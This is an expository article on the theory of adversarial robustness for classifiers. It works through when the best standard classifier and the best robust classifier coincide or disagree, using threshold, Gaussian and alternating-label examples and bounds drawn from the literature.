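# Adversarial robustness radius and standard accuracy: when the best standard classifier and the best robust classifier disagree

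## Standard loss, robust loss and the classifiers that minimise them

A classifier is a rule that gives a label to every possible input, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. People usually judge a classifier by how often it mislabels new inputs of the kind it will be used on. In the 2010s, researchers found a weakness that this error rate doesn't measure. Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can change the label that a highly accurate image classifier gives it. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in systems that read traffic signs, recognise speakers and judge the sentiment of a text. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and whoever looks for one the adversary.

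The discovery led to a second way of judging classifiers, by how often some small change to the input would produce a wrong label. A classifier with high standard accuracy may do badly on this measure, and engineers who train for it often give up some standard accuracy. Some of that drop may come from scarce data or poor training, but some may be unavoidable, because for some data distributions no single classifier is best on both measures, even when the distribution is fully known. Whether one exists depends on the distribution and on how large a change the adversary may make.

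### The two losses

Each input x is a point in a space with a distance. For example, a thousand-pixel image is a list of a thousand brightness values, and the distance between two images may be the straight-line distance or the largest change in any single pixel. Each input has a label y, which is 0 or 1, and the pairs (x, y) are drawn from a probability distribution P. The regression function η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given x. If η(x) is 0 or 1 for every x, the input determines the label, and the labels are called deterministic. If η(x) = 0.7, then 30% of cases with input x have the label 0, and no classifier can be right about all cases with that input.

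The standard loss of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels an input as it comes:

L₀(h) = P[ h(x) ≠ y ]

For the robust loss, choose a distance r, the robustness radius, and let the adversary move any input by up to r. The robust loss is the probability that the adversary can reach a point with a wrong label:

Lᵣ(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ y for some z within distance r of x ]

The radius is the same for every input, and y remains the label of the original x after the adversary perturbs it. Some authors prefer definitions that let the true label change with the perturbation.

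We can compute both losses by hand for a threshold classifier on a line. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with η(x) = 0.1 to the left of ½ and η(x) = 0.9 from ½ onwards. Let h give the label 0 to the left of ½ and the label 1 from ½ onwards. It mislabels one input in ten on each side, so L₀(h) = 0.1. Now take r = 0.05. Inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 can be moved across the threshold, so each counts as an error whatever its true label. These inputs make up 0.1 of the total. The other 0.9 cannot reach the threshold, and h still mislabels a tenth of them. Hence Lᵣ(h) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

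The stretch from 0.45 to 0.55 is what Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, call the margin area of h: the inputs that lie within r of a point to which h gives the other label. It accounts for the whole difference between the two losses. If h mislabels x, the input counts towards both, since the adversary can simply leave it where it is. If h labels x correctly, the input counts towards the robust loss exactly when some point within r has the other label, which is to say when x lies in the margin area. Adding the two cases gives

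Lᵣ(h) = L₀(h) + P[ h(x) = y and x lies in the margin area of h ]

In the example, the margin area has probability 0.1 and nine tenths of it is correctly labelled, so the second term is 0.09 and the robust loss is again 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The second term cannot be negative, so the robust loss is never below the standard loss, and the two are equal at r = 0. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) based a training method on this identity in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. One part of the method favours correct labels, and another pushes the boundary away from the data.

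Geometrically, the second term measures a strip of width r on each side of the boundary between the two labels, weighting each side by the correctly labelled inputs there. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, treat it as a kind of perimeter. A low robust loss therefore requires few errors and little boundary where data are dense.

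### Why the robust optimum cannot be found point by point

Standard loss can be minimised separately at each point, because the label chosen at x does not affect the loss anywhere else. At x, the label 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the label 0 with probability η(x), so the best rule picks the likelier label. Where η(x) is exactly ½, either label will do. Any classifier that minimises standard loss is a Bayes classifier, and its loss is the Bayes risk. The threshold classifier above is a Bayes classifier, and the Bayes risk in that example is 0.1.

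A classifier that minimises robust loss at a given r is a robust-optimal classifier (also called a robust Bayes or adversarial Bayes classifier). The point-by-point recipe does not work for robust loss, because the label at one point affects the loss of every input within r of it. If we change the threshold classifier's label at the single point 0.8 from 1 to 0, the standard loss stays at 0.1, because an input of exactly 0.8 has probability zero. But the robust loss rises from 0.19 to 0.28, because every input between 0.75 and 0.85 can now be moved to a point labelled 0.

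Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, give an example in which choosing the most likely class at each point does not minimise robust loss. Three classes on a line have Gaussian distributions of equal width, centred at −μ, 0 and μ. The outer two each make up 35% of the data and the middle one 30%. The middle class is the most likely near 0, so the Bayes classifier predicts it on an interval there. In the case they plot, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a smaller robust loss. It misclassifies every input from that class, but it has only one boundary, compared with the Bayes classifier's two.

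With two labels on a line, one can work out what replaces the pointwise comparison. Write p₁ and p₀ for the densities of the inputs with label 1 and label 0, each scaled by how common its label is. Suppose that a classifier switches from 0 to 1 at the point a and has no other switch within 2r. The adversary then wins on inputs with label 1 up to a + r, and on inputs with label 0 from a − r onwards. Moving the switch slightly to the right loses some more of the former, at a + r, and rescues some of the latter, at a − r. At the best position the two effects cancel, which gives the necessary condition that Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, works with for continuous densities:

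p₁(a + r) = p₀(a − r)

At r = 0 this reduces to p₁(a) = p₀(a), which holds where η = ½ and the Bayes classifier switches class. For r > 0, the best boundary a depends on the data at two points 2r apart, neither of which is a.

### Existence, and why there are usually many

There is no general formula for the robust-optimal classifier, so it is not obvious that such a classifier exists. Classifiers might get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust loss without any of them reaching it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, rule this out for ordinary d-dimensional space and any norm, provided that the inputs of at least one class have a density (roughly, that the class is not concentrated on single points or on a thin surface). Their proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose robust losses approach the lowest value, picks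 out a subsequence whose regions converge, and shows that the limit reaches that value. They added the density condition as a correction to the version they first published. Bungert and colleagues prove existence under different conditions, which cover both data with a density and data consisting of finitely many points.

With three labels, assigning a single label to each point may not be enough to minimise the robust loss. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the best robust classifier has to spread its prediction equally over the three labels at one point. This problem does not arise with two labels.

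Minimisers need not be unique, and one reason is empty space. Labels in a region without data don't affect the standard loss. They do affect the robust loss if the region lies within r of some data, because the adversary can move a data point to a place where the label is wrong. Labels farther out affect neither loss. Bungert and colleagues use an example with four equally likely points at the corners of a square, say (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), where opposite corners share a label. Let r = 1. Any classifier that gives each corner's label to the whole disc of radius 1 around it has a robust loss of 0, whatever it does in the rest of the plane, so infinitely many classifiers are robust-optimal. A Bayes classifier only has to label the four corners correctly. It could put the wrong label everywhere else and have a standard loss of 0 and a robust loss of 1.

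That last classifier is not a sensible one, so we can learn little about the data from its failure. The two losses conflict only if no classifier minimises both.

The square also shows when it matters whether the adversary can move an input by exactly r. When r = 1, the discs around neighbouring corners touch at a single point, such as (0, 1). Bungert and colleagues, like Chowdhury and Urner, allow only moves strictly shorter than r (an open ball), so the adversary cannot move an input from either corner to that point, and the lowest robust loss is 0. Awasthi and colleagues also allow moves of exactly r (a closed ball), so the adversary can move inputs from both corners to the point, where any label is wrong for one of them, and the lowest robust loss is ½. Both conventions give 0 for r below 1 and ½ for r above 1. In general they differ only over inputs whose distance from the other label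 is exactly r, which have probability zero if the inputs have a density.

Robust-optimal classifiers can also differ in regions that contain data, and then their standard losses may differ too. In an example from Frank, the inputs between −1/4 and 1/4 have label 0 and density 1/5, while the rest of the interval from −1 to 1 has label 1 and density 3/5. The Bayes classifier matches every label, so its standard loss is 0, but its robust loss at r = 1/8 is 0.2. The classifier that always answers 1 is robust-optimal at this radius, and both of its losses are 0.1, the share of inputs with label 0. If that classifier is changed to answer 0 between −1/8 and 1/8, its standard loss drops to 0.05. Its robust loss does not rise, because the change only affects inputs between −1/4 and 1/4, which all counted as robust errors already. Choosing carefully among the robust-optimal classifiers can thus recover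 some of the lost accuracy, though not all of it in this example.

Frank counts such variants as equivalent, because relabelling the stretch in any way leaves the robust loss unchanged, and calls the robust-optimal classifier unique if all other robust-optimal classifiers are equivalent to it. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points to a distribution for which even this looser uniqueness fails at every positive radius, although the Bayes classifier is unique.

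### Conflict between the losses and difficulty of learning

All of this assumes that P is known, but people who train classifiers have only a sample from it. Their classifiers can fall short for reasons unrelated to a conflict between the two losses. The sample may be too small. Awasthi and colleagues cite a learning problem in which achieving low robust loss provably takes more examples than achieving low standard loss. They also cite problems that are easy to learn without robustness but become computationally intractable when robustness is required. The model may also be too simple to represent the boundary needed for the data.

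Training can also miss the robust-optimal classifier, because minimising robust loss directly is intractable and in practice one minimises a smoother substitute. Many convex substitutes for standard loss eventually lead to a Bayes classifier. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), no convex substitute for robust loss leads to a robust-optimal classifier on every distribution. For data with a density, convex substitutes do so exactly when the robust-optimal classifier is unique in Frank's sense.

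In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues separate these shortfalls from the unavoidable part. Write L₀* for the Bayes risk and Lᵣ* for the lowest robust loss that any classifier attains. Then

Lᵣ(h) − L₀* = [ Lᵣ(h) − Lᵣ* ] + [ Lᵣ* − L₀* ]

More data, richer models and better training can shrink the first bracket. The second depends only on the distribution P and the radius r, so it remains even if we know P completely.

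The second bracket can be positive even when the same classifier minimises both losses. In the threshold example at r = 0.05, the lowest robust loss is 0.19, so the bracket is 0.09, yet the threshold at ½ minimises both losses. The adversary makes the problem harder without changing the best classifier. The losses conflict only if no Bayes classifier attains Lᵣ*. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this happens for two Gaussian classes of unequal size, and they stress that the result holds regardless of the training method, the amount of data or computation, and the class of models.

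## When one classifier minimises both losses

Two Gaussian classes of unequal size have no classifier that is best on both losses, but many other distributions do. The easiest of these to recognise are the ones where the adversary costs nothing: the lowest robust loss Lᵣ* equals the Bayes risk L₀*. Chowdhury and Urner prove exactly when this happens:

Lᵣ* = L₀* if and only if some Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability zero.

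In other words, some Bayes classifier must have a boundary with practically no data within r of it. The threshold example doesn't meet this condition, because its data run right up to the boundary at ½. But suppose we cut that interval at ½ and slide the right half 0.2 to the right. The inputs now lie between 0 and 0.5, where η = 0.1, and between 0.7 and 1.2, where η = 0.9. A threshold at 0.6 is a Bayes classifier with loss 0.1. For any r up to 0.1, its margin area falls inside the gap, so its robust loss is also 0.1. On each side, one label in ten still differs from the classifier's prediction, but this noise does no harm here because it doesn't change which label is more likely.

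### The proof

Suppose first that some Bayes classifier h has a margin area of probability zero. The robust loss of any classifier exceeds its standard loss by the probability of correctly labelled inputs in its margin area. This probability is zero for h, so Lᵣ(h) = L₀(h) = L₀*. Every classifier's robust loss is at least its standard loss, which is at least L₀*, so Lᵣ* = L₀* and h minimises both losses.

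For the other direction, suppose that every Bayes classifier has a margin area of positive probability. Take any Bayes classifier h. It always picks the likelier label, so it is right at least half the time, and this holds inside its margin area too. The adversary turns all of those correct answers into errors, which gives

Lᵣ(h) ≥ L₀* + ½ P[ x lies in the margin area of h ] > L₀*

Any classifier that is not a Bayes classifier has a standard loss above L₀*, and its robust loss is at least as high as its standard loss. So no classifier, Bayes or not, has a robust loss of L₀*.

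The proof also needs a robust-optimal classifier to exist. Without one, robust losses could get arbitrarily close to L₀* without reaching it, and Lᵣ* would then equal L₀*. Bungert and colleagues prove existence for the open balls that Chowdhury and Urner use. Awasthi and colleagues prove it for closed balls and only expect the result to extend to open ones.

### When the robust loss can be zero

A robust loss of exactly zero is a stronger condition than one classifier minimising both losses. If Lᵣ(h) = 0, then L₀(h) = 0 too, which is possible only if the labels are deterministic, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

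The classes must also be far enough apart. Let x be an input of class 1 and x′ an input of class 0, and suppose that both can occur in the data, in the sense that any ball around x, however small, contains class-1 inputs with positive probability, and likewise for x′ and class 0. If x and x′ are less than 2r apart, their midpoint

m = (x + x′) / 2

is less than r from each of them. A classifier has to give m some label. If it answers 0, the adversary wins on x by moving it to m, and also wins on every class-1 input close enough to x. If it answers 1, the adversary wins in the same way on x′ and the class-0 inputs around it. Either way the robust loss is positive. A robust loss of zero therefore requires opposite classes to be at least 2r apart.

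The distance is 2r rather than r because the adversary can move each input by up to r, so two inputs within 2r of each other can both reach a common point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls two such inputs adversarially indistinguishable and uses families of these pairs to derive a lower bound on the robust loss of every classifier.

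Deterministic labels and a class separation of at least 2r are also sufficient when the balls are open. A classifier can then give each point the label of the nearer class. If the adversary moves a class-1 input by less than r, the input ends up less than r from class 1 and more than r from class 0, so it keeps its label. With closed balls, a separation of exactly 2r may not be enough, as in the four-point square at r = 1. Whether common image datasets meet the condition has to be measured.

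The midpoint argument also works for noisy labels if we replace each input's label with its more likely label. If η = ½ has probability zero, then Lᵣ* = L₀* exactly when the inputs with η above ½ are at least 2r from those with η below ½. Chowdhury and Urner call a distribution strongly separable if this is true for some positive r.

### Three meanings of "coincide"

The statement that the standard and robust optima coincide can mean that the two lowest losses are equal, that some classifier minimises both losses, or that every minimiser of one loss also minimises the other. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

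Equal losses are enough for a shared minimiser, as the proof above showed. They also make every robust-optimal classifier a Bayes classifier. If h is robust-optimal and Lᵣ* = L₀*, then

L₀* ≤ L₀(h) ≤ Lᵣ(h) = Lᵣ* = L₀*

and all the terms must be equal. Anyone who finds a robust-optimal classifier in this situation gives up no standard accuracy.

The reverse is false. In the example with the gap, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 is a Bayes classifier. If the threshold is 0.5 and r = 0.1, the adversary can push inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 across it. These inputs make up a tenth of the data, and nine tenths of them are correctly labelled, so the robust loss is 0.19 when 0.1 is possible. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 have the same standard loss because they differ only where there are no data. Chowdhury and Urner therefore use a Bayes classifier they call margin-canonical, which labels each point of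 empty space like the nearest region that contains data. Here, that puts the threshold at 0.6. If any Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability zero, this one does, so it is the only one we need to check.

Even without empty space, a Bayes classifier need not be robust-optimal. In the original threshold example, relabelling the single point 0.8 raised the robust loss but left the standard loss unchanged. The claim that every Bayes classifier is robust-optimal only makes sense if we ignore such changes.

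A shared minimiser, for its part, doesn't need equal losses, as the same example showed at r = 0.05. Once the losses differ, however, a robust-optimal classifier may no longer be a Bayes classifier, even where a shared minimiser exists. Frank gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with η = ¼ up to 0 and η = ¾ beyond it. The only Bayes threshold is 0. But for r up to ⅓, every threshold t between −r and r is robust-optimal. The inputs within r of t make up a fraction r of the data and all count as robust errors. Each of the others gets its likelier label, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The robust loss is therefore

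r + (1 − r)/4

wherever t lies in that range, while the standard loss is ¼ + |t|/4. At r = 0.2 all these thresholds have a robust loss of 0.4, but their standard losses run from 0.25 to 0.30. Someone who minimises only the robust loss could end up with any of them.

### Two equally common Gaussian classes

With Gaussian classes the two lowest losses can be far apart while the best classifier stays the same. Let the two labels be equally common, and let the inputs with label 0 have mean −1 and those with label 1 have mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The threshold at 0 is a Bayes classifier. It mislabels class-1 inputs that fall below 0, and class-0 inputs that fall above it, so its standard loss is Φ(−1), or about 0.159. An adversary with radius r also wins on class-1 inputs between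 0 and r and on class-0 inputs between −r and 0. The robust loss is therefore

Lᵣ(h) = Φ(r − 1)

which is about 0.309 at r = 0.5.

For r up to 1, no classifier has a lower robust loss than this threshold, not even one with many boundaries. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this by considering one attack, which moves every class-1 input left by r and every class-0 input right by r. The moved classes are again Gaussian, with means 1 − r and −(1 − r). Since the adversary can also choose other attacks, any classifier's robust loss is at least its ordinary error on the moved data, which is at least the Bayes risk of that data, Φ(r − 1). The threshold at 0 attains this bound, so it is robust-optimal.

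At r = 1 the moved classes coincide, and every classifier is wrong half the time on them. A stronger adversary can still use a shift of 1, so for r above 1 the lowest robust loss stays at ½, and a classifier that always gives the same answer attains it. The threshold at 0 does worse, with a robust loss of about 0.69 at r = 1.5. Beyond r = 1, therefore, no classifier minimises both losses, and the standard loss of the robust-optimal classifier jumps from 0.159 to 0.5.

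The same numbers follow from a general formula. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, consider any two equally common classes and pair the inputs of one with the inputs of the other. Let D be the smallest share of pairs that must be more than 2r apart, however one arranges the pairing. Then

Lᵣ* = ½ (1 − D)

In the Gaussian example, if we pair each class-0 input x with the class-1 input x + 2, every pair is exactly 2 apart. So for all r ≥ 1, D = 0 and the lowest robust loss is ½. At r = 0.5, the best pairing leaves about 38% of pairs more than 1 apart, which again gives a lowest robust loss of 0.309.

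Frank treats the general case on a line, with equally common classes, means μ₀ < μ₁ and a common standard deviation σ. The threshold midway between the means is robust-optimal exactly when

r ≤ (μ₁ − μ₀)/2

and the constant classifiers are robust-optimal exactly when r is at least that large. The spread σ affects how much loss the adversary can cause, but not the radius at which the best classifier changes. Below that radius the robust-optimal classifier is unique in Frank's sense, so here every robust-optimal classifier is a Bayes classifier, even though the lowest losses differ at every positive r.

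Dobriban and colleagues extend the result to any number of dimensions. Their classes have means −μ and μ, where μ is now a vector, and variance 1 in every direction. The adversary can move an input a straight-line distance of up to r, with r below ‖μ‖. They show that the robust problem has the same solution as a standard problem in which each mean has moved a distance r towards the other. When the classes are equally common, the Bayes boundary is the flat surface halfway between the means, at right angles to the line that joins them. Moving both means inwards by the same amount does not change this boundary. The lowest robust loss is Φ(r − ‖μ‖), so the number of dimensions matters only through the distance between the means.

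The proof also shows that for every classifier, some classifier with a flat boundary does at least as well on both losses. This is because, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when we extend it by r in every direction.

### What symmetry contributes

In one dimension, the best boundary a must satisfy the condition from the previous section, p₁(a + r) = p₀(a − r). The densities of the two balanced classes are mirror images around 0, so p₁(r) = p₀(−r) for every r, and a = 0 always satisfies the condition. If one class is more common, this symmetry no longer holds and the boundary moves as r grows.

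Symmetry alone doesn't make 0 a good boundary. When r is above 1, the boundary at 0 still satisfies the condition but is the worst possible threshold. The condition requires only that small shifts in the threshold have no first-order effect on the loss, which is true at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

In several dimensions, whether one classifier minimises both losses also depends on how the adversary's changes are measured. Bhagoji and colleagues find that one classifier is optimal at every radius if the distance measure matches the spread of the Gaussian classes, as straight-line distance does when the variance is the same in every direction. For other distances, the optimal classifier can change with r, even when the classes are equally common. In one case they work out, every coordinate has variance 1 and the adversary can change each by up to r. The Bayes classifier weights each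 coordinate by its mean in μ. When these means are positive, the robust-optimal weight is the mean minus r, or zero if the mean is less than r.

For example, we can add a second coordinate to the Gaussian problem above, so that μ = (1, 0.5), and set r = 0.5. The Bayes classifier uses both coordinates and has a standard loss of about 0.132 and a robust loss of about 0.327. The robust-optimal classifier ignores the second coordinate, because the adversary can completely cancel the difference between the classes there. Its standard loss is 0.159 and its robust loss is 0.309, as before. Neither classifier minimises both losses, although the classes are as balanced as they were in the earlier problem.

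### When one label is always at least as likely

Classes can also overlap completely without any conflict between the losses. Suppose η is never above ½, as could happen in screening for a rare disease if even the most suspicious scan meant only a 30% chance of illness. Always answering 0 ("healthy"), whatever the scan shows, is then a Bayes classifier. It has no boundary, so its margin area is empty at every radius, and by the theorem Lᵣ* = L₀* for all r. Both equal the share of inputs with label 1. The same holds with the labels swapped if η is never below ½.

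This is the only case in which the lowest robust loss equals the Bayes risk at every radius. If η is above ½ for some of the data and below ½ for some other part, take one typical input from each part. Once 2r exceeds the distance between them, the adversary can move either input to their midpoint, and the lowest robust loss is higher than the Bayes risk.

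## Classes closer together than the radius

When the adversary can move two inputs of opposite classes to a common point, the lowest robust loss rises above the Bayes risk, but a single classifier can still minimise both losses. In the simplest case, with only two inputs, the radius has to double before no classifier can minimise both.

### Two inputs with opposite labels

Let the data consist of two equally likely inputs, x₀ and x₁, a distance d apart. The label is always 0 for x₀ and always 1 for x₁. Any classifier that gets both right is a Bayes classifier, and the Bayes risk is 0. For a numerical example, let x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1 on the real line, so that d = 1.

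At r = 0.4, the adversary can move x₀ as far as 0.4 and x₁ as far as 0.6. A threshold at 0.5 labels every point the adversary can reach correctly, so its standard and robust losses are both 0. This is possible at every radius below d/2.

At r = 0.6, the adversary can move either input to any point between 0.4 and 0.6. Any label there is wrong for one of them, so every classifier has a robust loss of at least ½. The classifier that always answers 1 has exactly this robust loss. It is right on x₁ even under attack and wrong on x₀, so its standard loss is also ½. A classifier with a threshold at 0.2 has the same robust loss but a standard loss of 0, so it minimises both. The adversary can't push x₁ below 0.4, so x₁ keeps its label, and x₀ is misclassified only under attack. At every radius between d/2 and d, a threshold between the two inputs minimises both losses if it is less than d − r from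 one of them.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates this with two nearby points whose balls intersect, and notes that no classifier can be accurate and robust at both. A classifier can still be accurate at both and robust at one, but not if it uses the symmetric boundary, the threshold at 0.5. That threshold also has a standard loss of 0, but the adversary can push both inputs across it, so its robust loss is 1.

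At r = 1.2, the adversary can move each input onto the other, so any classifier that gets both inputs right has a robust loss of 1. A constant classifier still has a robust loss of ½, the lowest possible. Any other classifier with a robust loss of ½ must give the same label to everything within r of one input, including the other input. So every robust-optimal classifier gives both inputs the same label and gets one of them wrong. Chowdhury and Urner use this case, with d smaller than r, to prove that for every radius there are distributions on which any Bayes classifier and any robust-optimal classifier disagree on half the data.

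Each of the radii d/2 and d belongs to the range below it if the balls are open and to the range above it if the balls are closed.

Now suppose that x₀ makes up a share w < 1/2 of the data. A classifier that always outputs 1 has a robust loss of w, and when the balls overlap, no classifier has a lower one. In that case, the robust-optimal classifiers are those that output 1 everywhere in the ball around x₁.

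| Radius | Lowest robust loss | Lowest robust loss among classifiers that get both inputs right | Standard loss of robust-optimal classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| below d/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| between d/2 and d | w | w | 0 or w |
| above d | w | 1 | w |

With w = 0.1 and r above d, minimising the standard loss gives a robust loss of 1 when 0.1 was possible. Minimising the robust loss does less harm, giving a standard loss of 0.1 when 0 was possible.

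When labels are deterministic, the second figure can't exceed ½. A classifier that always predicts the more common label has a robust loss equal to the share of the rarer class, which is at most ½. A robust-optimal classifier's robust loss can't be higher than that, and its standard loss can't be higher than its robust loss. With deterministic labels, its standard loss is also the share of the data on which it disagrees with a Bayes classifier, so the equal-weight example shows the largest possible disagreement for such data.

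### Correcting a classifier at no robust cost

The threshold at 0.2 is an instance of something more general. Suppose that the labels are deterministic, and let h be any classifier. Pick out the inputs in the data that have no input of the opposite class within r. Change h so that it gives each of these its true label, and leave its answers alone everywhere else, including in the empty space between the data. If h′ is the result, then

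Lᵣ(h′) ≤ Lᵣ(h)

To see why, take an input x of class 1 on which h is safe, so that h outputs 1 throughout the ball of radius r around x. The change switches a point to 0 only if it is an input of class 0 with no class-1 input within r. Every point in the ball has x within r, so none of them is switched to 0. Hence h′ also outputs 1 throughout the ball, and x is still safe. The same argument holds for inputs of class 0, with the classes swapped.

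If opposite classes never come within r of each other, the correction covers all the data, and h′ has a standard loss of 0. If h is also robust-optimal, h′ minimises both losses, so with deterministic labels the two losses share a minimiser at every radius below the class separation. A robust loss of zero is possible only at radii up to half the class separation.

The corrected classifier can look contrived. If we start from the constant answer 1 in the two-input example, the correction changes the label only at the point x₀, and any measurement error in the input would undo it. We can partly avoid this when r lies between s/2 and s, where s is the class separation, by extending each correction to every point closer than s − r to the corrected input. No such point is within r of an opposite-class input, because the two inputs would then be less than s apart. At r = 0.6 in the example, the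 correction extends 0.4 to each side of x₀.

When the radius exceeds the class separation, the proof no longer covers all the data, but the same classifier can still minimise both standard and robust loss. Put four inputs on a line at 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, with labels 1, 0, 1 and 0. Let the outer two each make up 40% of the data and the inner two 10% each. The class separation is 0.5. At r = 1, the inputs at 0 and 1.5 can reach a common point, and so can those at 2 and 3.5. Every classifier therefore loses at least one input from each pair to the adversary, so its robust loss is at least 0.2. A classifier that switches label at 1.2, 1.75 and 2.3 labels all four correctly and loses only the inner two, so it minimises both losses at twice the class separation. The inner two can also reach a common point, but this adds no robust loss because both are already lost when the outer two are protected.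 The two losses conflict when mislabelling some inputs protects others that would otherwise be lost.

### A radius slightly too large

Chowdhury and Urner also make a sharper claim, that a radius only slightly too large can produce disagreement on half the data even when the labels are deterministic. The claim uses the margin rate, which is the probability of the margin area of the margin-canonical Bayes classifier at radius r. For a tolerance τ, let R be the largest radius at which the margin rate is at most τ. According to their Observation 3, there is a strongly separable distribution for which the Bayes classifier and the robust-optimal classifier disagree on half the data at every radius above R. For the proof, they refer back to the construction with two inputs. The claim takes this form in their 2021 paper; a later version of the work appeared as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with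 Accuracy* (2022).

In the two-input example, the margin-canonical boundary lies halfway between the inputs. The margin rate is 0 up to d/2 and 1 beyond it, so R = d/2 for any τ below 1. At a radius just above d/2, the constant classifiers are robust-optimal and disagree with the Bayes classifier on half the data, as the observation requires. But the threshold close to x₀ is also robust-optimal, and it agrees with the Bayes classifier on all the data. The observation therefore holds for only some robust-optimal classifiers when the radius is between d/2 and d. It holds for all of them only when the radius exceeds d, which is twice R.

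The stronger reading also fails for other distributions, at least when labels are deterministic and τ is below ½. At radius R, all but a share τ of the data lie outside the margin area. On a straight line from such an input x to any input of the opposite class, the margin-canonical classifier gives every point within distance R of x the same label as x, so each of these points is at least as near to the class of x as to the other class. Since the classes are s apart, the point at distance R is at least s/2 from the other class, and the opposite-class input is therefore at least R + s/2 from x. At any radius between R and R + s/2, we can then correct the classifier at every such x without increasing the robust error. This gives a robust-optimal classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on at most a share τ of the data.

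If the radius is a little too large, minimising the robust loss may halve standard accuracy, but choosing a different minimiser can recover it. If the radius is large enough for the adversary to move inputs of one class onto the other, there may be no minimiser with higher standard accuracy.

### Classes that alternate without a gap

The corrections above use the empty space around the data. Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example with no such space. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is cut into pieces of length r whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. With r = 0.1, inputs up to 0.1 have label 0, those from 0.1 to 0.2 have label 1, and so on through ten pieces.

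The Bayes classifier labels every piece correctly, so its standard loss is 0. Its robust loss is 1, because every input is within r of a piece with the other label. The classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong on half the inputs, and perturbing an input never changes its output, so its standard and robust losses are both ½.

| Classifier | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0% | 100% |
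| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% |

No classifier has a lower robust loss than the constant one. To see this, we can pair each input x that has label 0 with the input x + r in the next piece, and these pairs cover all the data. The two inputs in a pair have opposite labels, and an adversary can move both to the same point, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them.

The pairing also shows that every robust-optimal classifier, not just a constant one, is wrong on half the data. A classifier with a robust loss of ½ must be safe on one input from almost every pair. If it is safe on x, it answers 0 on everything within r of x. That includes the partner x + r, where 0 is the wrong answer (with open balls, this can fail only on a set of inputs with probability zero). Likewise, if it is safe on x + r, it is wrong on x.

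Halving the radius does not bring back a shared minimiser here, although it did in the two-input example. With pieces of length 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, every input in the eight inner pieces is still within reach of a boundary, as is half of each end piece. So the Bayes classifier's robust loss is 0.9, and the constant classifier's is still ½.

### Many weak features that the adversary can reverse

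In both examples so far, inputs of opposite classes are obviously close together. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes data whose classes look well separated but are still within the adversary's reach. Each input has a label of −1 or 1, with equal probability. Its first feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and is the opposite value otherwise. It also has n weak features, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of c times the label, where c is very small. The adversary can change every feature by up to r.

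When n = 10,000 and c = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the noise largely cancels in the average of all 10,000, which has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time, far more often than the first feature. A classifier has to rely on the weak features to reach high standard accuracy.

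Let r = 0.06, which is 2c. The adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, so features that had a mean of 0.03 now have a mean of −0.03, as if they came from the other class. The average of the weak features now gives the right answer in only 0.13% of cases. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

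The distance between the classes depends on how we measure it. Leaving the first feature aside, the two class centres are 6 apart in straight-line distance, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An adversary who could move inputs a straight-line distance of 0.06 would lower the averaging classifier's accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.84%. But the centres are only 0.06 apart if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one feature.

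Tsipras and colleagues turn this into a bound. For r ≥ 2c, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p δ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. The averaging classifier has an error of 0.13%, so any classifier at least as accurate, including the Bayes classifier, can have at most about 2.6% robust accuracy.

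The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. The proof that Tsipras and colleagues give in the paper's appendix makes no assumption about the classifier's form, and it is short. Let u be the classifier's error rate on cases where the first feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on cases where it disagrees. Then

L₀(h) = p u + (1 − p) v

The attack makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class and leaves the first feature alone. So a case whose first feature agreed with its label now looks exactly like a case of the opposite class whose first feature disagrees. The classifier gets the attacked case right only when it would get that other case wrong, which happens at rate v. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked cases with a disagreeing first feature right at rate u. Its accuracy under this attack is

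p v + (1 − p) u

Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard loss, which gives the bound.

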